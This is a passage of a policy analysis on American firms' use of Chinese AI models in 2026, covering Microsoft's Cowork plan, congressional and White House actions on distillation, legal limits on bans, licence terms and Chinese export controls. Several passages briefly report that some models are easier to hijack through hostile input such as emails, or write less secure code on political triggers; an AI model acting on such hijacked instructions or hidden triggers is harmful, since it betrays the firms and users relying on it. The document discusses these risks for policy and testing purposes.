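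If Microsoft had made a DeepSeek derivative the default for routine work in Cowork, the number of large American firms using a Chinese model could have risen severalfold without any of them deciding to adopt one. By Microsoft's count, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were using Cowork in June and nearly 80 percent were by November, though a company counts as a user even if only a few of its employees have tried it. By comparison, only a small minority of the firms in Ramp's data were paying a platform for open models that summer.

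### The criticism and Microsoft's answer

Critics objected mainly to the model's origin. Constantin noted that Microsoft was considering a Chinese model just as Washington was cracking down on foreign AI. In *Après l'échec de Copilot en raison de défaillances techniques et sécuritaires*, the French site Developpez.com called the plan highly controversial because foreign governments and large companies had already banned DeepSeek. It argued that business customers would face both Copilot's existing faults and the dispute over Chinese technology. Microsoft was also open to a charge of inconsistency because it had told the Senate a year earlier that its employees could not use the DeepSeek app.

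Microsoft told Axios that the model would be optional, that Azure would host it, and that the company had adjusted it to reduce bias.

Hosting the models on Azure addresses the concern about data, as it did for R1. It also addresses the charge of inconsistency, since Microsoft's staff ban applied to an app that sends data to China.

Even if Cowork 1 was optional, people could have used it without choosing it. According to ilyagrebnov, Microsoft intended Auto, Cowork's default setting, to use Anthropic's models for visual work, OpenAI's for research, and Cowork 1 for everyday tasks. If Cowork 1 had been derived from a DeepSeek model, a user who kept the default would have relied on it for much of her routine work. She could have chosen another model, and her employer could have turned Cowork 1 off, but neither would have had a reason to do so without knowing its origin. Microsoft did not explain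 to Axios whether customers would have to opt in or opt out.

The adjustment for bias is the hardest part to judge. Microsoft did not describe the changes or publish tests of them. Further training can make a model's answers about Taiwan more balanced, which matters when someone asks Cowork for a briefing on a supplier there. But CrowdStrike found that political words in a prompt could also make R1 write less secure code, and a developer who tests only for slanted answers would miss this problem. It is not known whether V4 has the same fault.

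Microsoft's answer did not cover hijacking, which does the most harm in products like Cowork that read emails from strangers and can send messages in the user's name. CAISI had found DeepSeek's 2025 models much easier to hijack than American ones, and it reported no hijacking results for V4. Microsoft tested whether attackers could manipulate Cowork into unauthorised actions, but the application card describes a version that ran on Anthropic's models, so a new model would need the same tests.

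Whichever model it uses, Cowork asks the user for approval before it sends an email or schedules a meeting. That would stop many hijacked actions. But a user can tell it to stop asking about similar actions for the rest of a conversation, and someone who approves many messages in an afternoon may stop reading them closely.

Hosting or fine-tuning also could not settle the position of defence contractors. The 2025 defence act bars them from using DeepSeek's models in their work for the Pentagon, but does not make clear whether the ban covers fine-tuned versions. A contractor that used Cowork for such work would have needed a lawyer's opinion on Cowork 1, or could have turned it off to be safe. Either way, it would first have had to know which model Microsoft had started from.

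## How Washington responded in the second half of 2026

By early December 2026 no federal rule stopped a private American company from using a Chinese model for its private customers. The binding rules covered government systems and defence work, and mainly targeted DeepSeek. Washington's other actions in the second half of the year were inquiries, accusations, warnings or plans. Companies that had built products on Kimi or Qwen still had to guess which of these would lead to laws.

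### The House inquiry and the charge of distillation

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee, opened their joint inquiry on 29 April with letters to Airbnb and to Cursor's maker, Anysphere. In the letter to Airbnb, they accused American firms that adopt Chinese models of "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). A congressional committee can demand records and subpoena them if a company refuses, but it cannot forbid a company to use a model.

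The letter to Anysphere focused on distillation. Six days earlier, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell their services in China, so a developer there would open many accounts under false names or through intermediaries, send large numbers of questions, save the answers and train its own model on them. The chairmen argued that this copies an American model's abilities but not its safeguards, which puts those abilities within reach of criminals and hostile states. Their concern about misuse is reasonable, but it matters less to the furniture shop, because a distilled model that answers questions about refunds is no more likely to leak a customer's address than one trained another way.

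A bill introduced in the House that spring would impose penalties, including sanctions, on foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Its sponsor, Republican Bill Huizenga, called such extraction the latest form of Chinese economic coercion.

The accusations became more specific after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot may have run a covert platform to distil American models and may have trained on advanced systems it had no permission to obtain, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The head of Nvidia, which makes the chips in those systems, disagreed with the White House account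 (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Nvidia has an interest in disputing it, since proof that its banned chips reach China would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales.

That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies if it found that they had stolen intellectual property through distillation, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations on 27 July and threatened countermeasures.

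The White House was careful to accuse companies rather than open-weight models in general. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), this distinction could let the government act against Moonshot without broadly restricting the models that American start-ups rely on. In practice, companies and their models are hard to separate, because a start-up that has built its product on Kimi K3 needs Moonshot for the next version of the model.

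### The options short of a ban

Officials were looking for ways to limit Chinese models well before Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reported on 20 July that parts of the administration had already tried to introduce de facto bans. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the options those sources described.

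In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office had considered warning businesses about the models. Commerce officials had circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, using their powers over technology supply chains. A proposed executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability if somebody compromised them.

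The liability order would probably have had the largest effect on ordinary firms. If a hijacked Qwen assistant had given a stranger the furniture shop's customer records, the American host would have had to pay, although it did not train Qwen and cannot fully test it. The host would then have raised its price or dropped the model, and its customers would have moved to something else even without a ban. The order would not have affected firms running Qwen on their own machines.

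Officials who worried about harming innovation blocked all of these measures. By July several of those officials had left and the advocates of tighter control had gained influence. Axios' sources expected a mix of procurement rules, threats of Entity Listing and publicity about security flaws, which one of them described as "slower and more durable" than a ban. Just Security's *Regulate Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* also lists other proposals from the same debate, including a declaration of national emergency, warning letters from financial regulators and appearances before hostile congressional committees.

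Diplomacy had also held the administration back in June, when it put off listing DeepSeek.

### What the law allows

Each of these tools applies at a different point between a Chinese developer and an American user, and how much a firm should worry about a tool depends on where it applies.

American firms can still download Zhipu's models even though Zhipu is on the Entity List. ChinaTechNews.com's summary therefore overstates the effect of a listing when it says that one would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology without a licence. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for an American host to send Moonshot engineering data or controlled software while the two worked on running Kimi, and it could deter investors and partners.

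Export controls work much better on a closed model. Khawam recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government could therefore take two American models off the market within hours, but it has no comparable way to withdraw a Chinese model whose weights are public.

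The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers come closer to a real ban. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in May 2019, the department can prohibit the purchase, installation or use of information technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary's control if it finds an unacceptable risk. It used these powers in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States, and in January 2025 to bar Chinese software from connected cars. It could use them against Qwen too. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than the one on cars, because a few dozen carmakers can certify where their software comes from, while thousands of firms may hold a copy of Qwen, some under another name. In the Kaspersky case the department did not penalise customers who kept using the product, and it might again target hosts and vendors instead.

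Procurement conditions are the safest tool legally, since the government may decide what it buys. Congress used this power against DeepSeek in the 2025 defence act, and the Department of Homeland Security used it in October 2026 against DeepSeek technology in civilian agencies' systems. In December 2025, Garbarino and Moolenaar had urged the Pentagon to list DeepSeek and 16 other firms as Chinese military companies, which would restrict the Pentagon's dealings with them. Procurement rules have limited reach because a firm with no federal customers can ignore them.

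Sanctions are the most severe option. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency, and the Treasury can then freeze a company's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, American cloud companies could not share revenue from Kimi with it, and American developers could not buy access to Moonshot's own service. A law in force since 2023 also provides for sanctions on foreign companies that benefit from serious theft of American trade secrets, but the government would have to show that a model's answers, which any paying customer can read, count as secrets.

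Free downloads may be harder to restrict because IEEPA exempts "informational materials". Congress added the exemption in 1988 so that presidents could not use sanctions to keep out foreign books and films, and later extended it to cover any format. In 2020 two federal courts relied on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Lawyers could argue that a published file of model weights is also informational material, especially as Treasury regulations apply the exemption to works that are complete at the time of the transaction. The government could answer that weights are closer to a machine than to a book, since people run them rather than read them. The outcome is uncertain. The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers also derive from IEEPA, so the same argument could be used against a supply-chain rule.

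Free-speech law raises a further obstacle. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and the Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign political propaganda by post. A law that banned Qwen because its answers favour the Chinese Communist Party would restrict speech for its viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or shut it down in the United States, but it relied on the data that TikTok collected about Americans. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but hardly one on weights that run on a company's own machines and send nothing to China. To ban such weights, the government would have to rely on evidence of hidden behaviour or insecure code, and those test results are mixed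 and vary from model to model.

### August and September: a framework, an advisory and a bill

The AI framework that the White House published in August did not cover open models, and it left policy on Chinese models unchanged from July. The framework depends on voluntary cooperation from developers, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Washington was unlikely to get that from Moonshot or Alibaba. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

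On 8 September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The NSA's participation recalls the warnings that Axios had described in July, but the advisory dealt more with how the companies had built their models than with the danger of using them. It has no legal force, so it does not prohibit companies from using models such as Qwen.

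Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the success of Chinese models. An unnamed American official told Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), that Washington regards it as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do distil their own models, but the American complaint concerns false accounts and breaches of the sellers' terms.

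American developers acted without waiting for the government. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic stopped users in October from altering earlier parts of a conversation with its Claude models, which makes it harder to extract the models' reasoning in bulk. It also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. These defences may slow the next Chinese model but do not affect those already published. Zhou also found that by mid-October the government had added no company to the Entity List over distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it.

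Congress took up a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in early September. The bill follows the strategy that Axios' sources had described, which combines official warnings with help for American competitors. Like the Huizenga bill, it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January.

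### November: the disclosure plan

According to The Jerusalem Post, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the website-disclosure plan that Reuters reported on 18 November, but it was unclear whether the plan would become a formal rule. Reuters described it as a "name and shame" campaign that would let the administration stay broadly opposed to AI regulation.

The plan has merit because it would tell customers which services use Chinese models, but a notice that names only the model would tell them little about the risk. Airbnb told Reuters that the few Chinese models it uses all run through approved American providers, which keep the data separate. A traveller who read "this service uses Qwen" would probably assume that her messages went to China. A useful notice would have to explain who runs the model and what it does. The administration would also have to decide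 whether a model derived from a Chinese one, such as Cursor's Composer 2, counts as Chinese.

A disclosure rule is easier to defend in court than a ban, because American law lets the government require businesses to publish facts. That power is limited when the purpose is to embarrass. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of a rule that made companies state on their websites that their products had not been found free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. The court held that the government could not force a company to condemn its own goods. A statement that an assistant runs on Qwen is more neutral, but officials would weaken their case if they described their aim as shaming.

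### The House committees' report

Two days later Garbarino and Moolenaar published their findings. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the committees' seven-month inquiry drew on documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, classified briefings, and closed-door meetings with agencies, industry and academics. The committees therefore had better information about the three companies than any journalist did. But three companies are a small sample for claims about the whole economy, and outsiders cannot check the evidence in the classified annex.

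The first of the report's five findings is that American companies already use Chinese models widely and that much of this use is hard to trace. The evidence supports this, at least for software companies. The second finding is that firms choose these models for their price, flexibility and near-leading performance, and that the United States lacks an open-weight rival that competes on both price and performance. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* lists American open models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling. These had not displaced Chinese models by October, when the three most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese.

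The committees also found that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities taken from American models. The public evidence does not support the word "much", because Reuters' sources disagreed about it.

Their fourth finding is that China gives weights away as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and that it has now begun to take advantage of that dependence. They cite an order from China's cabinet, the State Council, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also point to state investment funds and subsidised computing that help developers bear heavy losses. These sources show that parts of the Chinese state want dependence, but not that a start-up such as Moonshot publishes weights for that reason, since publishing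 is also an inexpensive way to win users abroad. The last finding, that the risks are growing as the models improve and that ordinary tests may miss some of them, agrees with the results from CAISI and CrowdStrike.

The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, systematic government testing of Chinese models, and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, Smalley reported. It also recommends that companies keep an AI bill of materials, which lists every model inside a product. Such a list would help the furniture shop more than anything else in the report, because the vendor of its support software would have to tell it that the product descends from Qwen. The list would work only if vendors knew where their models came from and reported it honestly.

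The report doesn't ask for a ban on private use. The chairmen's July letter to DoorDash had been milder than their tone in April, referring to "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive uses. Perhaps seven months of talking to the companies had changed their view of what was practical. On the day the report came out, they asked President Trump to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products. Trump had returned hours earlier from meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, where he had spoken warmly of China.

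### How far the Huawei comparison holds

The report's foreword compares Chinese models with DJI's drones and with the cheap Huawei and ZTE network equipment that small rural carriers kept buying after the official warning of 2012. The committees conclude that each time the response to an early warning came "far too late".

Chinese AI models resemble Huawei equipment in the first half of its history. They are cheap and good enough, official warnings have come early, and firms have carried on using them. The foreword's point that models are harder to trace is fair. An inspector can find a Huawei radio on a mast, but a company can rename a model and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

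The Huawei comparison is weaker on security risk. It fits a service run by the Chinese developer fairly well, but it fits a self-hosted model poorly. Network equipment carries other people's traffic, and its maker usually keeps some access for maintenance and updates. Model weights downloaded to an isolated server have no link to the company that trained them, and an attacker who wanted to exploit a flaw in them would still have to reach the system that runs them.

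The comparison with Huawei and ZTE equipment is weakest on the cost of removal, the committees' main reason for acting soon. Replacing a radio means buying a new one and sending a crew up the mast, while replacing a model mostly means changing software and testing the result. DoorDash's slowest replacement would take up to six months. Five engineers who each cost $250,000 a year would cost about $625,000 over that time. The $5 billion that Congress provided to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment would pay for 8,000 such projects. This estimate assumes that an equally good replacement exists, and the cost would be much higher if no American open model came close. That possibility supports the report's first recommendation, an American alternative, more than it supports the restrictions.

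### The defence bill and the status of each measure

Any of this is most likely to become law through the annual defence bill, as in 2025. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the 2027 bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). AI, Taiwan and supply chains were among the main subjects of the China provisions in both versions (The Star, 2026, *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill*). On 3 December lawmakers were still negotiating over several issues, including stricter controls on chip exports. The 2025 act's ban on DeepSeek in defence work applies whatever they decide.

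| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 defence act, section 1532 | Bars DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems and contract work | Law |
| Homeland Security order of October | Bars DeepSeek technology from civilian agencies' IT systems | Binding on agencies |
| Entity Listing | Restricts exports to a named developer | Zhipu listed since 2025; DeepSeek and Moonshot not listed |
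| Liability order for hosts; supply-chain rules on open models | Would make hosting costly, or forbid some uses | Drafted or discussed, never issued |
| Sanctions over distillation | Would forbid dealings with named developers | Threatened in July; none reported |
| September advisory | Accuses six companies of distillation | Published; no legal force |
| Bill on American open models | Would promote them and publicise Chinese models' risks | Before Congress in September; no enactment reported |
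| Website disclosure | Would make firms name the Chinese models they use | Under discussion; no formal proposal |
| House report | Twelve recommendations, including a bar in federal contract work | Advice only |
| 2027 defence bill | Could carry new limits on Chinese AI | Still in negotiation on 3 December |

### Who wants restriction, and who would gain from it

An unusual alliance of companies opposed restrictions in July. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir backed a letter on 24 July that urged policymakers to preserve access to downloadable models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). They argued that open weights support research and competition and give firms control over their own data. Just Security reported that 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight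 models, and that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined it. Many of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon host them, and the smaller firms build on them. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they make the number of signatories weak evidence about the security risk.

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, made the sharpest charge of protectionism, writing on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' sources partly supported him, saying that large AI companies or their allies had brought the administration proposals against open models every few months. A ban would have helped OpenAI and Anthropic, whose prices Chinese models undercut.

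However, their public positions were more complicated than Sacks suggested. OpenAI joined the 24 July letter against restriction. Anthropic did not sign it, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban. He wanted developers to test the most capable models more strictly, wherever they came from, along with tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation. The last two measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company still has a commercial interest in what it proposed. Still, a rule based on what a model can do would apply to a dangerous American model as well as to Kimi.

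Supporters of restriction answer that buyers will not weigh security on their own. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities always put lower initial costs ahead of safety, and that China understands this well. The example of Huawei supports his claim about rural carriers, but it is weaker evidence about software firms, which can try a model for a month and then drop it.

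Remler (2026) argues in *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that neither a ban nor indifference would serve American interests, and that the government should test the models, set standards for using them and restrict them where the danger is greatest. In June CNAS (2026), the think tank where he works, had proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release and write testing guidance for the cloud companies that host such models. An assessment done that quickly would catch a model that is easy to hijack but could well miss a hidden behaviour, since CrowdStrike needed tens of thousands of prompts to find R1's problem with Tibet.

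The two sides disagree less about the facts than about which risk should drive policy. If the main danger is that criminals will use Chinese models for hacking, keeping DoorDash from using Kimi does nothing to prevent it, as the attacks on South Korean banks suggest. If the danger is that a model will act against the firm that runs it, testing and limits in sensitive systems would address it better than a general ban. The best argument for going further is the risk of dependence on Chinese models, but this is also the hardest to prove in advance because it rests on what Chinese developers will charge or withhold in a few years.

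### Why an unclear risk can deter as well as a rule

Some people expected the government to get most of the effect of a ban without passing one. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who had earlier advised the Trump White House on AI, predicted in July that the government would regulate through "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The following months partly fit his prediction, with an advisory, an inquiry, a threat of sanctions and a plan for disclosure, but no ban.

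Doubt about a future ban can cancel the savings from using a Chinese model. For the company in the earlier example, which summarises 250,000 support cases a day, a Western-hosted DeepSeek model costs about $31,000 a year less than a cheap American one. If a sudden ban would force the company to spend $625,000 on replacing the model, a 5 percent chance of a ban each year cancels that saving. Nobody in Washington could have told the company that the chance was below 5 percent. Had it been using one of the most expensive American models, switching would have saved it $2.1 million, which would have outweighed even a certain ban. Doubt therefore deters firms most when they have little to gain.

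The threat of sanctions also has no clear limits. The furniture shop knows that the 2025 defence act leaves it free to use R1 for private customers, but it cannot know what sanctions would cover. It has to consider the widest version, which could include Qwen, derivatives and models already installed. The person who approves a Chinese model will be blamed if a ban follows, while the money saved will go unnoticed.

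Firms cannot easily fight a warning in court, either. A company can sue over a regulation, but judges normally review only an agency's final decisions, and a worried remark by the Treasury secretary is not one. This makes soft pressure attractive to officials whose formal powers are limited by the exemption for informational materials and the First Amendment. But in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. A general warning about insecure code would be lawful, but a regulator's private threat against a bank for running Qwen might not be.

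It is unclear how many firms the pressure deterred, but use of Chinese models on OpenRouter did not fall over the summer. The pressure probably worked best on suppliers to government, banks and other cautious customers, who would have hesitated anyway. A firm that still wants to use a Chinese model can reduce its exposure at little cost. TechRepublic recommends keeping an inventory of every base model and derivative, with its source, version, licence and hosting location, and testing a replacement in advance. The company in the example would then face a much smaller bill than $625,000, and a ban would have to be far more likely to make the Chinese model a bad choice.

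## Limits set in China and by the supply of chips

Even if the United States never restricts Chinese models, Western firms may not get the next one, or may get it late and on worse terms. Developers can keep the weights private or attach conditions to them, the Chinese government can control what leaves the country, and American chip rules can slow training.

### What the licences require

Developers license each version of a model separately, so a new version may have different terms from the last. The MIT licence, which is also common for ordinary software, allows any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek published V4 Pro under it, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang (Rong, 2026). Z.ai used the same licence for GLM-4.5 in 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, which is nearly as permissive. Companies of any size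 can host these models and sell access to them without paying the developer.

Moonshot has moved away from such terms. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2 under an MIT licence with one addition, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (quoted in Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The Kimi K3 licence, issued a year later, keeps this clause with the new name and adds a stricter one for hosts. If a company or any of its affiliates sells access to language models, and the group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months, the company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose.

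That threshold counts all of a group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. The blog Interconnected called it "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The threshold explains why Microsoft, Amazon and Google would negotiate with Moonshot over weights that anyone can download. Because the clause covers "any commercial purpose", Microsoft would need an agreement to put K3 into Copilot as well as to sell it on Azure, unless it used one of Moonshot's certified hosting partners.

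An agreement would probably raise prices without removing K3's price advantage. If a host that charges $16.50 per million output tokens had to give Moonshot 30 percent of its revenue, the most Moonshot reportedly asked for, the host would have to charge about $23.60 to keep the same income. That is still less than the $30 that GPT-5.5 cost in June.

The furniture shop could run K3 in its support chat without asking anyone, because it doesn't sell access to models and is too small for the naming clause. Airbnb is large enough for the clause to apply, so if it ran K3 on its own servers to answer customers, it would have to show "Kimi K3" in the chat, much as the Trump administration's disclosure plan would require. But the licence exempts internal use, such as summaries that only staff read, and anything that runs through a certified partner. A large company could therefore use K3 through such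 a partner and never name it, so customers can't rely on the clause to learn where a product's model came from.

Some licence terms affect small firms too. According to BestHub, MiniMax's M2.7 licence requires written permission for commercial use and counts any deployment of a fine-tuned version as commercial. A shop would therefore need MiniMax's consent to use a version of M2.7 trained on its own past chats.

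Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, its newest model, on 4 November 2026 (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). A firm upgrading from K3 should read the new licence first.

### Tencent's excluded territories

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, went further and excluded whole countries. Its licence for the image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). A designer in Berlin could download the files but would have no permission to use them.

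The most likely reason is legal caution. The EU and South Korea have passed general AI laws, and all three places enforce strict privacy rules, so a developer may give up those users rather than risk a dispute with regulators. Meta, an American company, similarly withheld the rights to its image-reading Llama models from European firms.

Tencent has since dropped the exclusion for at least one important model. In July 2026, users on the Hugging Face page for its language model Hy3 thanked the company for removing the EU block, though their comments did not mention Britain or South Korea. One user cited the licence of an older translation model, HY-MT1.5-7B, as an example of the earlier terms, so European firms cannot assume that the change covers everything Tencent has published.

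### Models that stay closed

Some of the strongest Chinese models have no public weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), and claimed that the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI. BestHub lists the earlier Qwen 3.6-Plus as available only through Alibaba's API, and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also closed. Rong mentions an open version of Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba has not given up open weights and seems to decide model by model.

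Without the weights, American and European hosts cannot offer Qwen4-Max on their own, so a firm that wants to use it has to send its data to Alibaba. China's National Intelligence Law applies to Alibaba wherever its servers are.

Closed weights also make security testing harder. CrowdStrike could run R1 without the developer's filters because its weights are open. Outside testers can only send questions to Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's service, and Alibaba can change the model between tests. Customers also cannot train a political slant out of the model.

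Alibaba could still license the weights privately to a Western cloud company, as OpenAI does with Microsoft. Chinese export policy has complicated this since October.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. According to Rong, a large model would need a licence if its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, if it had at least 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

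The ministries would also ban exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

Under the draft, the rules for a model that meets one of these conditions are stricter or looser depending on how the model leaves China. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) described the main cases in answers to journalists.

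| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| The developer's API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| New release of open weights | Licence needed, but nearly automatic |
| The developer's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, but it can be automatic |
| Unpublished weights installed with a foreign host or customer | Ordinary licence needed |

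The draft therefore does not restrict the developer's own service, the route that worries Western security officials most. It puts the heaviest burden on private transfers of closed weights to a Western host. Officials in Beijing would have to approve a licence for Qwen4-Max to run on Azure, but Alibaba could keep selling access to the model through its own API without a licence.

The immediate effect on open weights looks small. The ministry promised to approve releases almost as soon as developers file, and it presented this as support for open source. But developers would still have to file first, which would let the government refuse approval later. The malware provisions could matter sooner. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code and restrict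 technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. Leading general-purpose models can do both to some degree. Z.ai had already delayed publishing GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, and if officials applied these categories to general-purpose models, they could block the open release of a successor.

Under a requirement in force since 16 October, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore, sought a similar change of control when it agreed to a takeover by Meta for at least $2 billion. According to Rong, China's planning agency blocked the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. A Western company that fears losing access to a Chinese model probably cannot solve the problem by buying the developer.

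Within a week of the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company had replied to Reuters' request for comment, ChinaTechNews reported. The phrase "licensing rights" suggests that registration works as a permission, although the ministry described it as a way to learn what companies export and to guard against risks. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and registration continues until a final list takes effect.

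### The reported talks behind the draft

Chinese officials had discussed harsher measures. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report of 21 July that regulators were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on how to limit overseas transfers of advanced technology. The same month, Reuters reported that the talks covered possible restrictions on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and officials had not yet decided, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

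The companies reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and make it harder to win users abroad, as TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* noted. The October draft is close to the lighter end of the range, which suggests that the companies' argument influenced the government or that the government was never committed to the harsher options.

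President Xi Jinping had told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July that "we must encourage open source and openness". Webster cautions against reading that line alone, because Xi's next point was that AI must stay secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and control. The draft fits his reading, since it favours open releases but also sets up the means to control them. It fits poorly with the House committees' view that Beijing has a settled strategy to make foreigners dependent.

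Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said the draft could be a response to Western countries' own demands for sovereignty over AI and other key technologies (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The ministry denied that the draft was aimed at any country.

### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent them. A laboratory in Beijing could train a model over the internet at a data centre elsewhere in Asia that had bought its Nvidia chips legally. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*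 (2026).

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The implied current gap of about six months is plausible, since Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026.

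A slower release schedule would matter to Western users because the latest model falls further behind until the next one comes out. If each new Kimi is six months behind the best American model when it appears, releasing one a year instead of one every six months would increase the largest gap from twelve months to eighteen.

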